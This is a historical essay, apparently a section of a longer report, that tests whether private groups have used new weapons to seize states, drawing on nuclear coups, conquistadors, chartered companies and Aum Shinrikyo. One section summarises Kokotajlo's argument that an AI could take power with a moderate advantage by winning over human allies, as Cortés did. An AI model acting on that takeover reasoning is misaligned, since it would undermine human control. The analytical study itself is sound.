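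On either account, the plotters had more control over nuclear weapons than any other group of rebels in history, and their coup still collapsed in three days. They needed loyal soldiers to storm the Russian parliament, and a launch terminal could not help them get any. Nor could they plausibly threaten to use nuclear weapons on a crowd in their own capital. The briefcase had symbolic value. Feaver compares control of nuclear weapons in such crises to a totem, which new leaders want because it marks them as in charge. But taking the briefcase from Gorbachev did not persuade many Russians that he had been lawfully replaced.

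The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. For some months afterward, the joint command of its nuclear forces, led by Shaposhnikov, was supposed to answer to the heads of 11 new states but in practice answered to nobody. He and his chief of staff had two of the three nuclear briefcases. In January 1992 an assembly of officers demanded that the leaders of all the new states appear before it, but only two came. If nuclear weapons could turn officers into rulers, these men had an unusually good opportunity, but they did not take it. Shaposhnikov was loyal to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and Russia was paying for most of the forces. That spring Yeltsin created a separate Russian army, which left the joint command with little to do.

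Ukraine came closer than the officers to using the weapons as Dunn had predicted. By May 1992 the staff of two storage sites at air bases there had sworn loyalty to Ukraine, which gave it physical possession of some warheads but not the codes to arm them. The missiles on its territory were also a poor deterrent against Russia, because Moscow was too close for them to hit. Ukrainian military experts thought the country could eventually take full control, but advised against it because Ukraine could not afford to maintain a nuclear arsenal. The United States pressed Ukraine to give up the weapons and offered aid, and the government bargained over the terms. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. The weapons gave Ukraine leverage, but it was a state, with an army, a territory and foreign recognition that it had gained without them.

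Some people in Moscow still saw the briefcase as a source of personal power. When Yeltsin had a heart attack in late 1995, the head of his bodyguard, General Alexander Korzhakov, reportedly took the briefcase and said, "Whoever has the button has the power." Yeltsin dismissed Korzhakov in June 1996.

### Pakistan

Pakistan is the only one of the four countries where a coup succeeded after the state acquired nuclear weapons. It tested them in May 1998, and in October 1999 the army overthrew the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. A month later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (1999) pointed out that the coup had been bloodless but that future revolts might involve nuclear arms.

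Pakistan's army had been running the nuclear programme for six years before the 1999 coup, so it did not have to seize the weapons. In July 1993 a power struggle had forced the president and the prime minister to resign. The outgoing president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, did not trust the politicians who would follow, so he gave the programme's secret papers to the army chief. Later civilian leaders mostly avoided challenging this arrangement. Benazir Bhutto had already complained during her first term as prime minister that the president and the army kept her uninformed, although the then army chief denied it.

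By 1998 Sharif had the formal authority to make nuclear decisions, but the army had the papers, the people and the weapons. When he tried to dismiss the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, the other commanders sided with Musharraf, and troops arrested Sharif the same day. His authority over nuclear decisions did not help him. The generals would almost certainly have won without nuclear weapons too, as Pakistani generals had in 1958 and 1977. Their control of the weapons was a result of their political strength rather than its main source.

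Musharraf's own fall is further evidence of this. As president he chaired the National Command Authority, which decides on the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but the chairmanship gave him no way to stay in office. He had already given up command of the army when he resigned in August 2008, as a newly elected parliament prepared to impeach him.

Most of this history comes from the chapter by Feroz Hassan Khan, who argues that Pakistan was never in danger of losing control of its arsenal. He served in the army directorate that ran the programme from 1993 and in the organisation that replaced it, so he knows the subject well but has a reason to take a favourable view. Feaver doubts this conclusion because A. Q. Khan, the scientist who ran the uranium enrichment programme, secretly sold nuclear technology abroad. That trade continued for years under the same institutions. It shows how much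 one trusted insider could take out of a nuclear programme, although the scientist gained money and fame from it, and the buyers were states.

The risk of a split within the army is harder to judge. In 1995 Pakistan arrested 40 officers over a coup plot with alleged links to Islamist groups, and insiders took part in two attempts to kill Musharraf in 2003. By 2013 about 20,000 troops were guarding the nuclear programme. In Pauly and Sagan's account of Pakistan's form of the always/never dilemma, weapons locked in bases are safer from thieves but easier for India to destroy, and a crisis with India would put pressure on the generals to move them into the field. An attack on India by Pakistani militants could therefore make the weapons easier for other militants to steal.

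### How much the near misses prove

Nobody in these four countries used a captured nuclear weapon, but Pauly and Sagan explain that this does not by itself show that the safeguards worked. They compare such cases to a near miss between two aircraft, which is evidence both that collisions can happen and that pilots can prevent them. They suggest asking how close the disaster was, whether a planned safeguard or good luck prevented it, and whether anyone fixed the problem afterwards.

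The outcomes depended heavily on luck and individual decisions. Thiry could have done what Challe asked. The crew at Baku had to improvise to get off the runway. Sokov estimates that three officials in Moscow, acting together, were enough to take nuclear control away from the president. Soon afterwards, the Soviet and then the Russian government took the leader's bodyguards and communications out of the KGB's control, but Sokov thinks the military could still take over the nuclear command system if it isolated the president.

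Rebels could therefore plausibly capture a nuclear weapon one day, but they could not necessarily use it to take power. Henry Sokolski writes in the preface to the volume that if any of the four governments had lost control of its weapons, it would probably have fallen. The Soviet case is evidence against this, since Gorbachev lost his nuclear briefcase and returned to office within days. He did lose power four months later, but mainly because the republics left the union and Yeltsin took over its institutions. Even if a government did collapse, the people with the weapon would still have to get the army and officials to obey them.

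The Algiers case is less clear. If the generals had announced on Saturday that they had the bomb, some hesitant officers might have expected the revolt to succeed and joined it. The generals never made the announcement, so the case cannot show what effect it would have had, and Tertrais does not claim to know.

Almost everyone in these cases was an officer or an official, with rank, troops and legitimate reasons to be near the weapons. A private group would have none of these. If nuclear weapons added so little to the power of people with such advantages, they would probably not be enough for a private group to seize a state. The comparison is imperfect because rebel generals can try to win in other ways, so they have less reason to build their plans around a nuclear threat. A private group with a bomb would have little else to rely on, and might be more willing to use it.

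The evidence on private groups is thin. Besides the nationalists at Baku, Pauly and Sagan mention a January 1977 attack on an American army base at Giessen, in West Germany, reportedly by a left-wing group, the Revolutionary Cells. Nobody has established whether the attackers were after the nuclear weapons stored there. In 1981 the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group, kidnapped the American general James Dozier and questioned him about where NATO kept its nuclear weapons and how it guarded them. Police freed him after 42 days, and the group never got near a weapon.

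## Cases that seem to contradict the claim: conquistadors, chartered companies, adventurers and a sect

Private groups have used weapons far weaker than an atomic bomb to take over countries. Spanish adventurers overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas, and British companies conquered parts of India and southern Africa and governed them for decades. Five questions help decide whether such cases refute Davidson's claim. Was the group private? Was its technology new to the place? Had the group developed the technology itself? Was the target a functioning state? Did the group keep power?

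### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, some 15 horses and a few cannon. He meant to conquer the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. Its ruler, Moctezuma, let him into the island capital, Tenochtitlan, and Cortés later took him prisoner. In the summer of 1520 the city's people rose against the Spaniards and killed between 400 and 600 of them as they fled. Cortés came back the next spring with about 900 Spaniards, at least 50,000 local allies and 13 small warships for the lake around the city, and he captured Tenochtitlan that August.

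Francisco Pizarro started with even fewer men. In November 1532, his force of 168 Spaniards ambushed the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, at Cajamarca in northern Peru and killed at least 2,000 of his followers, most of them unarmed. Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro gave orders through his captive for several months, then killed him and ruled through other members of the Inca royal family.

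*Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion* (Kicza, 1992) reports that the Spaniards organised these expeditions as companies, in which a well-equipped man usually earned one share of the proceeds and a man with a horse earned two. The men at Cajamarca included 13 merchants, 12 clerks and 19 artisans, and few conquistadors had been soldiers. The Crown claimed a fifth of the gains but contributed little. Financial History (2016) quotes the governor of Panama assuring King Charles that early expeditions had gone ahead "without touching your majesty's royal treasury".

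Pizarro still does not count as private, because a royal contract of July 1529 had made him governor and captain general of Peru before he conquered it. Cortés is a better candidate. He sailed under the authority of the governor of Cuba, then repudiated him by founding Veracruz, whose council declared itself independent of Cuba and appealed to the king. The governor sent about 900 men to arrest Cortés, who defeated them with fewer than 300 Spaniards and recruited the survivors. The king made Cortés governor of Mexico only in 1522, so for three years he had no valid commission, although he always claimed to be acting for the Crown. Kicza writes that expeditions that found a rich territory usually disowned their sponsors, and that the king usually backed the winner because he could do little else.

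The conquistadors' steel, horses and guns were new to the Americas but ordinary in Europe, and none of these men had invented or improved them. Few carried guns. Kicza writes that crossbows remained the preferred missile weapon and that the Spaniards fought best at close quarters, with steel blades.

Neither man founded an independent state. Cortés had almost complete authority in Mexico until 1528, when the Crown sent a court with executive powers, and a viceroy followed in 1535. Rivals murdered Pizarro in 1541. His brother Gonzalo then led a settlers' revolt, and his forces killed the first viceroy of Peru in battle. The Crown's next representative, the priest Pedro de la Gasca, arrived without an army but with the power to grant pardons. He won over Gonzalo's fleet and then many of the settlers. When the two sides met near Cuzco in April 1548, most of Gonzalo's men deserted. Gonzalo had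 held Peru by force for more than three years and lost it when his followers decided that the king would win, which broadly fits Singh's theory of coups.

### Whether a modest lead is enough

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests to argue that a small force can take over a large part of the world without overwhelming superiority. He added a third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo stressed that all three men began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they invaded and quarrelled with their own side. Their technology was better, but their opponents could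 still kill them. He thought they also made better diplomatic decisions because they had more experience with unfamiliar societies.

In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described a military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror wins a small battle, which brings in allies for the next one, and gradually becomes the obvious person to follow. About 98% of the army Cortés led was native. If this account is right, an AI would need only a moderate advantage and human allies to take power, not miraculous weapons.

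Kokotajlo called the conquests examples of non-state entities conquering states, "so to speak". The qualification matters because the conquerors had or claimed royal backing. The king of Portugal had approved Afonso's plan and made him governor of Portuguese India. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that Cortés and Pizarro may have gained their first audiences only because they claimed to represent a powerful king. His main argument does not depend on whether the forces had royal backing, because it concerns how small they were.

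Several readers objected that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor after about 80 days in power. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and so started the civil war. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three histories. For *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down forecasts and then checked them against a long nineteenth-century history. He judged there that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, partly because the disease also killed many of the Spaniards' allies.

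His other reason, that Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months before the epidemic, is doubtful. In *Burying the White Gods*, Townsend (2003) compared the surviving accounts and found that the story of Moctezuma's early arrest comes largely from Cortés, who needed to convince the king that he had been in control. Moctezuma was probably free until about April 1520, weeks before the uprising. But Townsend agrees that disease did not decide the war, because it weakened both sides.

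The role of local allies is a more serious objection. The historian Matthew Restall argues that the Spaniards had so many local allies that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives, according to Publishers Weekly's summary of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Library Journal's summary of *Conquistadors and Aztecs* reports a similar conclusion by the historian Stefan Rinke, that Cortés could not have stormed Tenochtitlan without hundreds of thousands of Indigenous supporters who had their own reasons to fight. A commenter on Kokotajlo's forecasts added that the Aztec and Inca empires were fairly new and very unpopular, and that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

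Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or died in battle without allies, but argues that technology kept the allies loyal. Cortés burned more than ten villages in Tlaxcala before the Tlaxcalans joined him, and their warriors could not stop his horsemen. Ships mattered even more, with seven arriving with men and supplies in mid-1520 and three more early in 1521. Many allies left after a Spanish defeat during the siege and, by Cortés's account, returned just after another ship brought powder and crossbows.

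These explanations are compatible, since the Spaniards' technology made them useful allies and the Aztecs were unpopular enough that many people were willing to join the attack. That supports Kokotajlo's account of how conquests grow but limits it to places where the attacker can find a population with grievances and preferably has a secure base overseas. Spaniards without an empire to divide often did badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, the officer who had failed to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived.

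### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company was a company-state, a chartered trading company that also raised armies, taxed and governed. Queen Elizabeth I granted its first charter in 1600, and the company spent most of the next 150 years trading from fortified ports. A quarrel with Siraj-ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, then gave it a chance to choose his replacement.

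In 1757 the Company's commander, Robert Clive, and a family of Bengali bankers, the Jagat Seths, secretly offered the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals. On 23 June the armies met at Plassey. The nawab had about 50,000 men and 50 heavy guns, which French officers commanded, according to the National Army Museum. British Battles' *The Keystone Battle for the British in India* counts 950 European and 2,100 Indian troops on Clive's side, with eight light cannon and two howitzers. A rainstorm soaked the nawab's gunpowder, but Clive's gunners had covered theirs with tarpaulins. Mir Jafar kept his large contingent out of the fighting, and the rest of the nawab's army broke. The Past's *A victory of significance* describes the preparations as "plotting a coup", a fair description because the Company won mainly by dividing the nawab's commanders.

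Mir Jafar became nawab and owed the Company enormous sums. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company could now pay soldiers out of Indian revenue, and it used them to conquer more territory. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company was sovereign over 20 million people and had an army of 50,000.

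The East India Company took over a large, rich country and kept it for about a century. It had private shareholders and chose its own directors. But the Crown had authorised it to make war, and 250 of Clive's men at Plassey belonged to a royal regiment, the 39th Foot. Its technology also weakens it as a counterexample, because flintlock muskets and field guns were not new to India and the Company had invented neither. Its clearest military advantage was in drilling Indian infantry to fire in volleys, a method the French had already used there. Rivals such as Mysore and the Marathas adopted similar methods and sometimes beat it.

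### How Britain took control of the Company

The British government began to restrain the Company when the Company ran out of money. A famine had killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people, the share price had collapsed, and in 1772 the directors asked for financial help. Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and in return imposed the Regulating Act of 1773, which placed its territories under a governor-general and council whose first members Parliament named. The India Act of 1784 went further by creating a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the Company's civil, military and financial policy.

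In 1788 the House of Commons put Warren Hastings, the former governor-general, on trial before the Lords for abuses in India. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, called the East India Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant". The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795, but Parliament kept tightening control. It ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and barred it from trading in 1833, leaving it only as an administrator. A huge uprising began among the Company's Indian soldiers in 1857. After British and loyal Indian troops had suppressed most of it, Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown in 1858. The Company remained a legal entity until 1874.

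Parliament intervened partly because the Company was badly managed. The political scientist Swati Srivastava proposes another reason in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, after studying the records of all 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Before conquering Bengal, the Company had treated its powers as a loan from the king. Afterwards, its officials in India and its directors in London increasingly claimed to rule by right. British politicians had been content to leave the source of the Company's authority vague, but they would not accept a rival sovereign based in the City of London.

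By 1803 the Company had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. It never turned them on Britain, and would have had great difficulty doing so. Most of the soldiers were Indians serving thousands of miles from Britain, under British officers with families and property at home. The directors and shareholders lived within reach of the British courts, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea between Britain and India. When the Crown later took over the army, many of the Company's European soldiers protested because nobody had asked for their consent, and about 10,000 took their discharge and went home. They wanted better terms and made no attempt to keep India for the Company.

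An investigation in 1693 found that the Company had bribed politicians at home, and the Company later supported friendly candidates instead. At one time about 40% of members of Parliament owned its shares, which helps explain why the state took 85 years to gain full control of it.

### Dalrymple's comparison with technology companies

The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the East India Company, compared it with today's technology companies in an August 2026 *New York Times* essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted. He argued that these companies are in many ways as powerful as the Company was at its height. Nvidia's stock-market value of more than $5 trillion is about equal to Germany's annual output. SpaceX launched around three-quarters of everything put into orbit in 2025, and the Company had a similar share of the shipping between Europe and Asia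 in the 1820s.

The comparison with Germany is weak, because a company's value is what investors would pay for all its future profits, while a country's output is what it produces in one year, and Nvidia could not spend its $5 trillion valuation on soldiers. Dalrymple's better evidence is Starlink, the SpaceX satellite network that Ukrainian forces used to communicate and to control drones. In 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, declined to provide coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval attack. A private owner thus affected a battle between two states by withholding a service, but he did not gain authority over either state.

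Dalrymple acknowledges that technology companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. The Company ruled because it had both, governing Bengal with soldiers it paid from Bengal's taxes. He is mainly concerned with companies' political influence at home, where the Company did bend British law to suit itself. He concludes that states can control corporations if they act in time, and gives China's treatment of Alibaba as a recent example.

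### Maxim guns against the Ndebele

The British South Africa Company is probably the closest example of a private group conquering a country with a new weapon. Cecil Rhodes, who had made a fortune in diamonds, obtained a royal charter for it in 1889. In 1893 it went to war with the Ndebele kingdom, in what is now western Zimbabwe, and promised each volunteer a 6,000-acre farm and a share of the captured cattle.

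About 700 company men advanced with five Maxim guns. The Maxim, which Hiram Maxim had built in London in 1884, used the recoil of each shot to load the next and could fire about 500 rounds a minute. The Ndebele king, Lobengula, had thousands of disciplined warriors, some with modern rifles that Rhodes's agents had given him in return for mining rights. They attacked the company's wagons near the Shangani River on 25 October and at Bembezi on 1 November, and lost at least hundreds of men, while the company lost only a few. Lobengula burned his capital and fled, and died soon afterwards. The guns made a great difference. In December the Ndebele surrounded and killed a patrol of 34 men who had no Maxim.

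The company governed the territory until 1923, but it was less independent than it looked. Rhodes was also prime minister of the Cape Colony, a British possession to the south. A Crown police force joined the invasion, and the company needed British troops to help put down an uprising in 1896. It had bought its Maxims from a manufacturer that also sold them to governments.

The same company soon tried the weapon against a better-armed opponent. In the last days of 1895 its administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, led 500 to 600 men with several Maxims into the Transvaal, a Boer republic with rich gold mines. He expected foreign workers in Johannesburg to rise in his support, but they did not rise in time. Boer riflemen fought from cover instead of charging, surrounded his force and made it surrender within four days. Rhodes had to resign as prime minister.

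### William Walker in Nicaragua

William Walker, an American lawyer and journalist, was more clearly a private actor than Rhodes. He sailed from San Francisco in May 1855 with fewer than 60 men, after one side in Nicaragua's civil war offered him land in return for military help. Local troops joined him. In October he crossed Lake Nicaragua by steamer and captured Granada, the other side's capital. He made himself commander of the army under a president of his choosing, and in July 1856 became president himself after a fraudulent election.

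Walker's men had good rifles and revolvers, which were better than most Nicaraguan weapons, but anyone with money could buy them. He relied more on a steamship line that carried travellers between New York and California through Nicaragua and brought him recruits. About 2,500 men eventually enlisted. After Walker confiscated the line's property, its principal owner, Cornelius Vanderbilt, stopped the ships and helped Costa Rica seize the steamers on the route, while armies from the rest of Central America closed in. Cholera and desertion further reduced Walker's force, and he surrendered to an American naval officer on 1 May 1857. He tried to return in 1860, and a Honduran firing squad shot him.

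Walker controlled Nicaragua's government for about nine months and then ruled in his own name for about ten more. A private group can therefore seize a country, at least briefly, when a civil war has already divided its army. Walker lost power when his supply of foreign recruits stopped, because he had too few Nicaraguan supporters to replace them.

### Kamehameha and the Hawaiian Islands

Kamehameha used imported weapons far more successfully, but he was not a private person. He already ruled part of the island of Hawaii in 1790, when one of his chiefs captured a small American ship with its cannon. Kamehameha detained two foreign sailors, Isaac Davis and John Young, who taught his men to use guns and became his advisers. He bought more arms from passing traders. By 1795 he had conquered all the main islands except Kauai and Niihau, whose ruler submitted in 1810. His dynasty lasted until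 1872.

Rival chiefs bought guns too, but Kamehameha obtained more, kept skilled foreigners to operate them, and already had warriors, priests and farmers who accepted him as a chief. This suggests that a new weapon is most useful to someone who can combine it with existing authority.

A largely private group also took over Hawaii without any new weapon. In January 1893 a committee of 13 white residents, mostly businessmen and lawyers, overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani with the help of a local militia. Several of the plotters had held public office. The queen gave way rather than fight the more than 160 American marines and sailors who had landed in Honolulu, and this force mattered more than the plotters' own rifles. The committee's allies governed until the United States annexed the islands in 1898.

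### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, came closest to the situation Davidson had in mind, because it was private, tried to produce its own weapons and wanted to replace a modern government. It first tried to win power through elections, running 25 candidates for parliament in 1990. All of them lost, including its leader, Shoko Asahara, who received 1,783 votes.

The sect then turned to weapons. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, including trained chemists and physicists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It bought a Russian helicopter, tried to manufacture rifles and acquired a sheep station in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Its attempted biological attacks killed nobody, but it also made sarin, a nerve agent that German chemists had discovered in 1938. It released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway on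 20 March 1995, killing 13 and injuring thousands. By then Asahara had organised his followers into "ministries" that imitated those of the Japanese state.

Asahara ordered the subway attack largely to disrupt a police raid he expected. About 2,500 officers raided the sect's buildings two days later, and in May police found him hiding in one of them. Japan executed him in 2018. The attack terrified people in Tokyo, but no soldiers or officials changed sides, and the government kept working.

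Japan eventually stopped Aum, but the police moved slowly, partly because they were wary of interfering with a religious organisation. The sect had been murdering opponents since 1989, and investigators found traces of sarin by-products near its compound months before the subway attack. A private group can therefore work on weapons for years in a well-run country, even after people become suspicious. Aum failed mainly because its weapons programmes largely did not work, and because killing commuters gave nobody a reason to obey it.

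### The version of the claim that survives

| Case | Private group? | Technology new to the place? | Developed by the group? | Functioning state? | Kept power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | Largely, until 1522 | Yes | No | Yes, with many hostile subjects | For a few years, under the Crown |
| Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | No, royal governor | Yes | No | Yes, but divided by civil war | Until his murder in 1541 |
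| East India Company in Bengal, from 1757 | Partly, under royal charter | Mostly not | No | Yes, with disloyal commanders | Yes, for about a century |
| British South Africa Company, 1893 | Partly, under royal charter | Yes | No | Yes, without machine guns or artillery | Yes, until 1923 |
| Walker in Nicaragua, 1855–57 | Yes | Barely | No | No, in civil war | No |
| Kamehameha in Hawaii, 1790–1810 | No, already a ruler | Yes | No | Several rival chiefdoms | Yes |
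| Hawaiian committee, 1893 | Largely, with American troops nearby | No | No | Yes | Until annexation in 1898 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, to 1995 | Yes | No | Made it, did not invent it | Yes | Never gained it |

The broad claim that no private group has used a new weapon to take over a country is too strong. The British South Africa Company is a counterexample unless its royal charter made it part of the state, and Cortés is another unless his loyalty to a distant king counts as a kind of commission. Both readings have some merit, but they make the claim depend on how "private group" is defined.

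The condition that the group developed the technology itself excludes every success in the table. Davidson included this condition in his claim, and it matters because a group that buys its weapons depends on a seller who may also supply its enemies, while a group that develops a weapon may be the only one to have it. The claim is even safer if it covers only modern states, meaning those with a professional army and police and an administration that reaches the whole country. Records of earlier periods are too thin to rule out that a band of warriors once invented a better weapon and conquered a kingdom with it. The defensible claim is therefore that no private group is known to have developed a decisive new technology itself and used it to seize a modern state.

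### How little a short record proves

The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it rests on fewer cases, which makes them weaker evidence that the next group would fail. If n groups have had a real opportunity and all have failed, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one succeeds at 1/(n + 2). That is 20% after 3 failures and about 4.5% after 20.

The rule assumes that every group has the same unknown chance of success, p, that one group's result does not affect another's, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any attempt. After n failures, each value of p gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, the probability of n failures in a row if that value is correct. The average of p under those weights is ∫p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

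The same conclusion follows without the assumption about starting probabilities. Suppose each group had a 20% chance of success. Three groups would all fail about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51), so three failures would be unsurprising. Twenty groups would all fail only about 1% of the time (0.8^20 ≈ 0.012).

Laplace's rule starts with too high a probability. Before any cases are counted, it gives a private group a 50% chance of taking over a country, which hardly anyone would believe. To start from 10% instead, one can add eight imaginary failures to the record. The estimate is then about 8% after 3 real failures and 3% after 20. With only 3 real cases, the estimate depends heavily on the starting probability.

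The other assumptions are doubtful too. Attempts are not independent when people learn from each other, and Pizarro talked to Cortés before he left for Peru. The chance of success also varies with the weapon and the target. Forces armed with Maxim guns won a war against the Ndebele but failed two years later in the Transvaal.

Deciding what to count as an opportunity is harder than the arithmetic. Many private manufacturers, including Maxim's own company, have developed new weapons, and none is known to have tried to overthrow its government. Counting them would produce a long record, but it would mostly show that arms makers prefer to sell weapons, and would be little evidence of what would happen if one tried to overthrow a government. Aum is the only clear case here of a group that made its own unconventional weapons and wanted to rule a modern state. Sarin did not give it a decisive advantage,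 so by a strict count there may have been no real opportunities.

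## Weapons, mass cooperation and who rules

There are few direct cases of private groups to study, so it helps to ask whether a general rule links weapons to political power. According to one long-standing theory, power is shared among as many people as it takes to use the dominant weapon. A ruler who depends on mass infantry needs its soldiers' support, while one who can fight with a small elite can ignore most of the population. A single aircrew could deliver an atomic bomb, so the theory implies that the bomb should have made governments much less answerable to their own people.

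### Orwell's rule

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the magazine *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, the English writer George Orwell asked how difficult atomic bombs were to make. President Truman's remarks suggested that a bomb took an enormous industrial effort, which only three or four countries could manage. Many people had believed that almost anyone would be able to build one once physicists had split the atom. Orwell thought that if they had been right, small states would have become the equals of great ones and the state would have lost much of its power over the individual.

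Orwell argued that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple, though he allowed for exceptions. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the flintlock musket had made the American and French revolutions possible because it was effective and simple enough to make almost anywhere. The later breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and it was easy to smuggle. He thought every military development after that had favoured the state. He counted five countries able to fight a major war in 1939 and three in 1945.

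He forecast that two or three super-states would have the bomb, tacitly agree not to use it on each other, and divide the world between them in a permanent "cold war". He expected a self-elected oligarchy to rule each super-state, and thought the bomb might deprive exploited classes and peoples of "all power to revolt".

### Andreski's participation ratio

The Polish-British sociologist Stanislav Andreski developed a similar idea in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) quotes his view that military organisation shapes a society mainly by distributing "naked power", the ability to use violence. Orwell's rule concerns the cost of weapons, but Andreski's main measure was the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in its armed forces. When the ratio is high, rulers have to share wealth and rights with many armed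 people, but when it is low, a small armed class can take more from everyone else.

Andreski supported his theory with cases from many civilisations. *The economics of early social stratification* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2009) retells three of them. In early Persia, large numbers of freemen fought on foot with bows and spears. After the Sassanid dynasty introduced costly heavy cavalry in the third century AD, the freemen disappeared and the peasants fell into harsh servitude. In Poland, heavily armed horsemen replaced a more simply equipped army, and peasants became serfs. In England, by contrast, the cheap longbow brought commoners into the army, and serfdom faded.

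Rowthorn and his co-authors also built a mathematical model of a farming society that produces this pattern. Warriors own the land and receive a fixed share of the harvest, a, while peasants get the rest. Raising and equipping a warrior's child costs c times as much as raising a peasant's. For both classes to keep up their numbers, the average warrior must have c times a peasant's income. In the long run, the number of warriors per peasant is a/(1 − a) divided by c. If warriors receive a third of the harvest and c is 5, there is one warrior for every ten peasants, and the average warrior has five times a peasant's income. If better armour raises c to 10, there is one warrior for every 20 peasants, and the average warrior has ten times a peasant's income.

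In this model the warriors' total share of the harvest never changes, and costlier weapons only reduce the number of people who divide it. Nobody in the model wins rights by threatening to rebel, so a link between costly weapons and inequality does not by itself show that armed people bargained their way to a better position.

The historical cases have other possible explanations too. The Black Death of 1348–49 killed a third or more of England's people, and the resulting shortage of workers is a more common explanation for the end of serfdom than the longbow. Allen and Leeson's account of the longbow also reverses Andreski's order of cause and effect. If French and Scottish kings rejected the weapon because they feared revolt, politics determined the choice of weapon.

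### Gunpowder, taxes and kings

Artillery seems to fit Orwell's rule well, but it did not always strengthen kings. Cannon were expensive, and they could destroy the castles from which nobles had defied the crown. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War* describes the French invasion of Italy in 1494 as a dramatic demonstration of the new siege guns. Cannon also helped anyone else who could pay for them. When the German knight Franz von Sickingen went to war against the Archbishop of Trier, three regional princes bombarded his castle at Landstuhl with cannon in 1523, and he died of his wounds. The victory strengthened the princes, who were rivals of the emperor.

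Guns also had a slower effect on government, by raising the cost of armies. The historian Michael Roberts argued in 1955 that infantry who fired in volleys needed so much drill that it no longer made sense to dismiss them after each campaign. Rulers therefore kept permanent armies, which grew and needed far more money and administration. Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, replied that permanent, regularly organised armies appeared wherever war was nearly continuous, and that Italian states had them in the fifteenth century, well before the tactics Roberts described. In later work Parker gave more weight to thick, low fortresses designed to resist cannon, because besieging and garrisoning them took so many men.

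In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly explained how these armies helped create the modern state. He compared Europe's rulers to racketeers who charge for protection against dangers they partly create themselves. Rulers needed money to fight enemies abroad and rivals at home. The offices they set up to collect it became permanent, and states that collected too little tended to lose. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* describes the process as something like an arms race, in which the leading powers spent up to and beyond the point of bankruptcy. The historian Jeremy Black argues instead that stronger states came first and made larger armies possible.

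On either account, gunpowder did not determine who would control the stronger state. French kings called no meeting of their national assembly, the Estates General, between 1614 and 1789. Over the same period the Dutch, who had pioneered the new drill, governed themselves as a republic. The English Parliament defeated one king in a civil war and later gained lasting control over taxation. An assembly could help a country fight, because people pay taxes and lend money more readily when their representatives oversee the spending. An expensive weapon can therefore make a ruler more dependent on taxpayers, which Orwell's rule leaves out.

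### Mass armies and the vote

If participation in war brings political rights, the mass army should have helped democracy. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) measured the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. The averages below cover only years when a country was at war.

| Century | Average size of army | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
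| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and his co-authors found that the share of people in the military hardly changed during Orwell's age of the musket and the rifle, with no significant jump after the French Revolution of 1789. They attribute the rise of mass armies to the railway. Before railways, armies had to live largely off the land they marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Armies grew markedly after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and shrank after about 1970, as missiles and other precision weapons made large numbers of soldiers less useful. Countries with longer railway networks also mobilised more people, even after adjustment for population, income and political system. However, Orwell may have been thinking of how easily rebels could get muskets,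 which the size of government armies does not measure.

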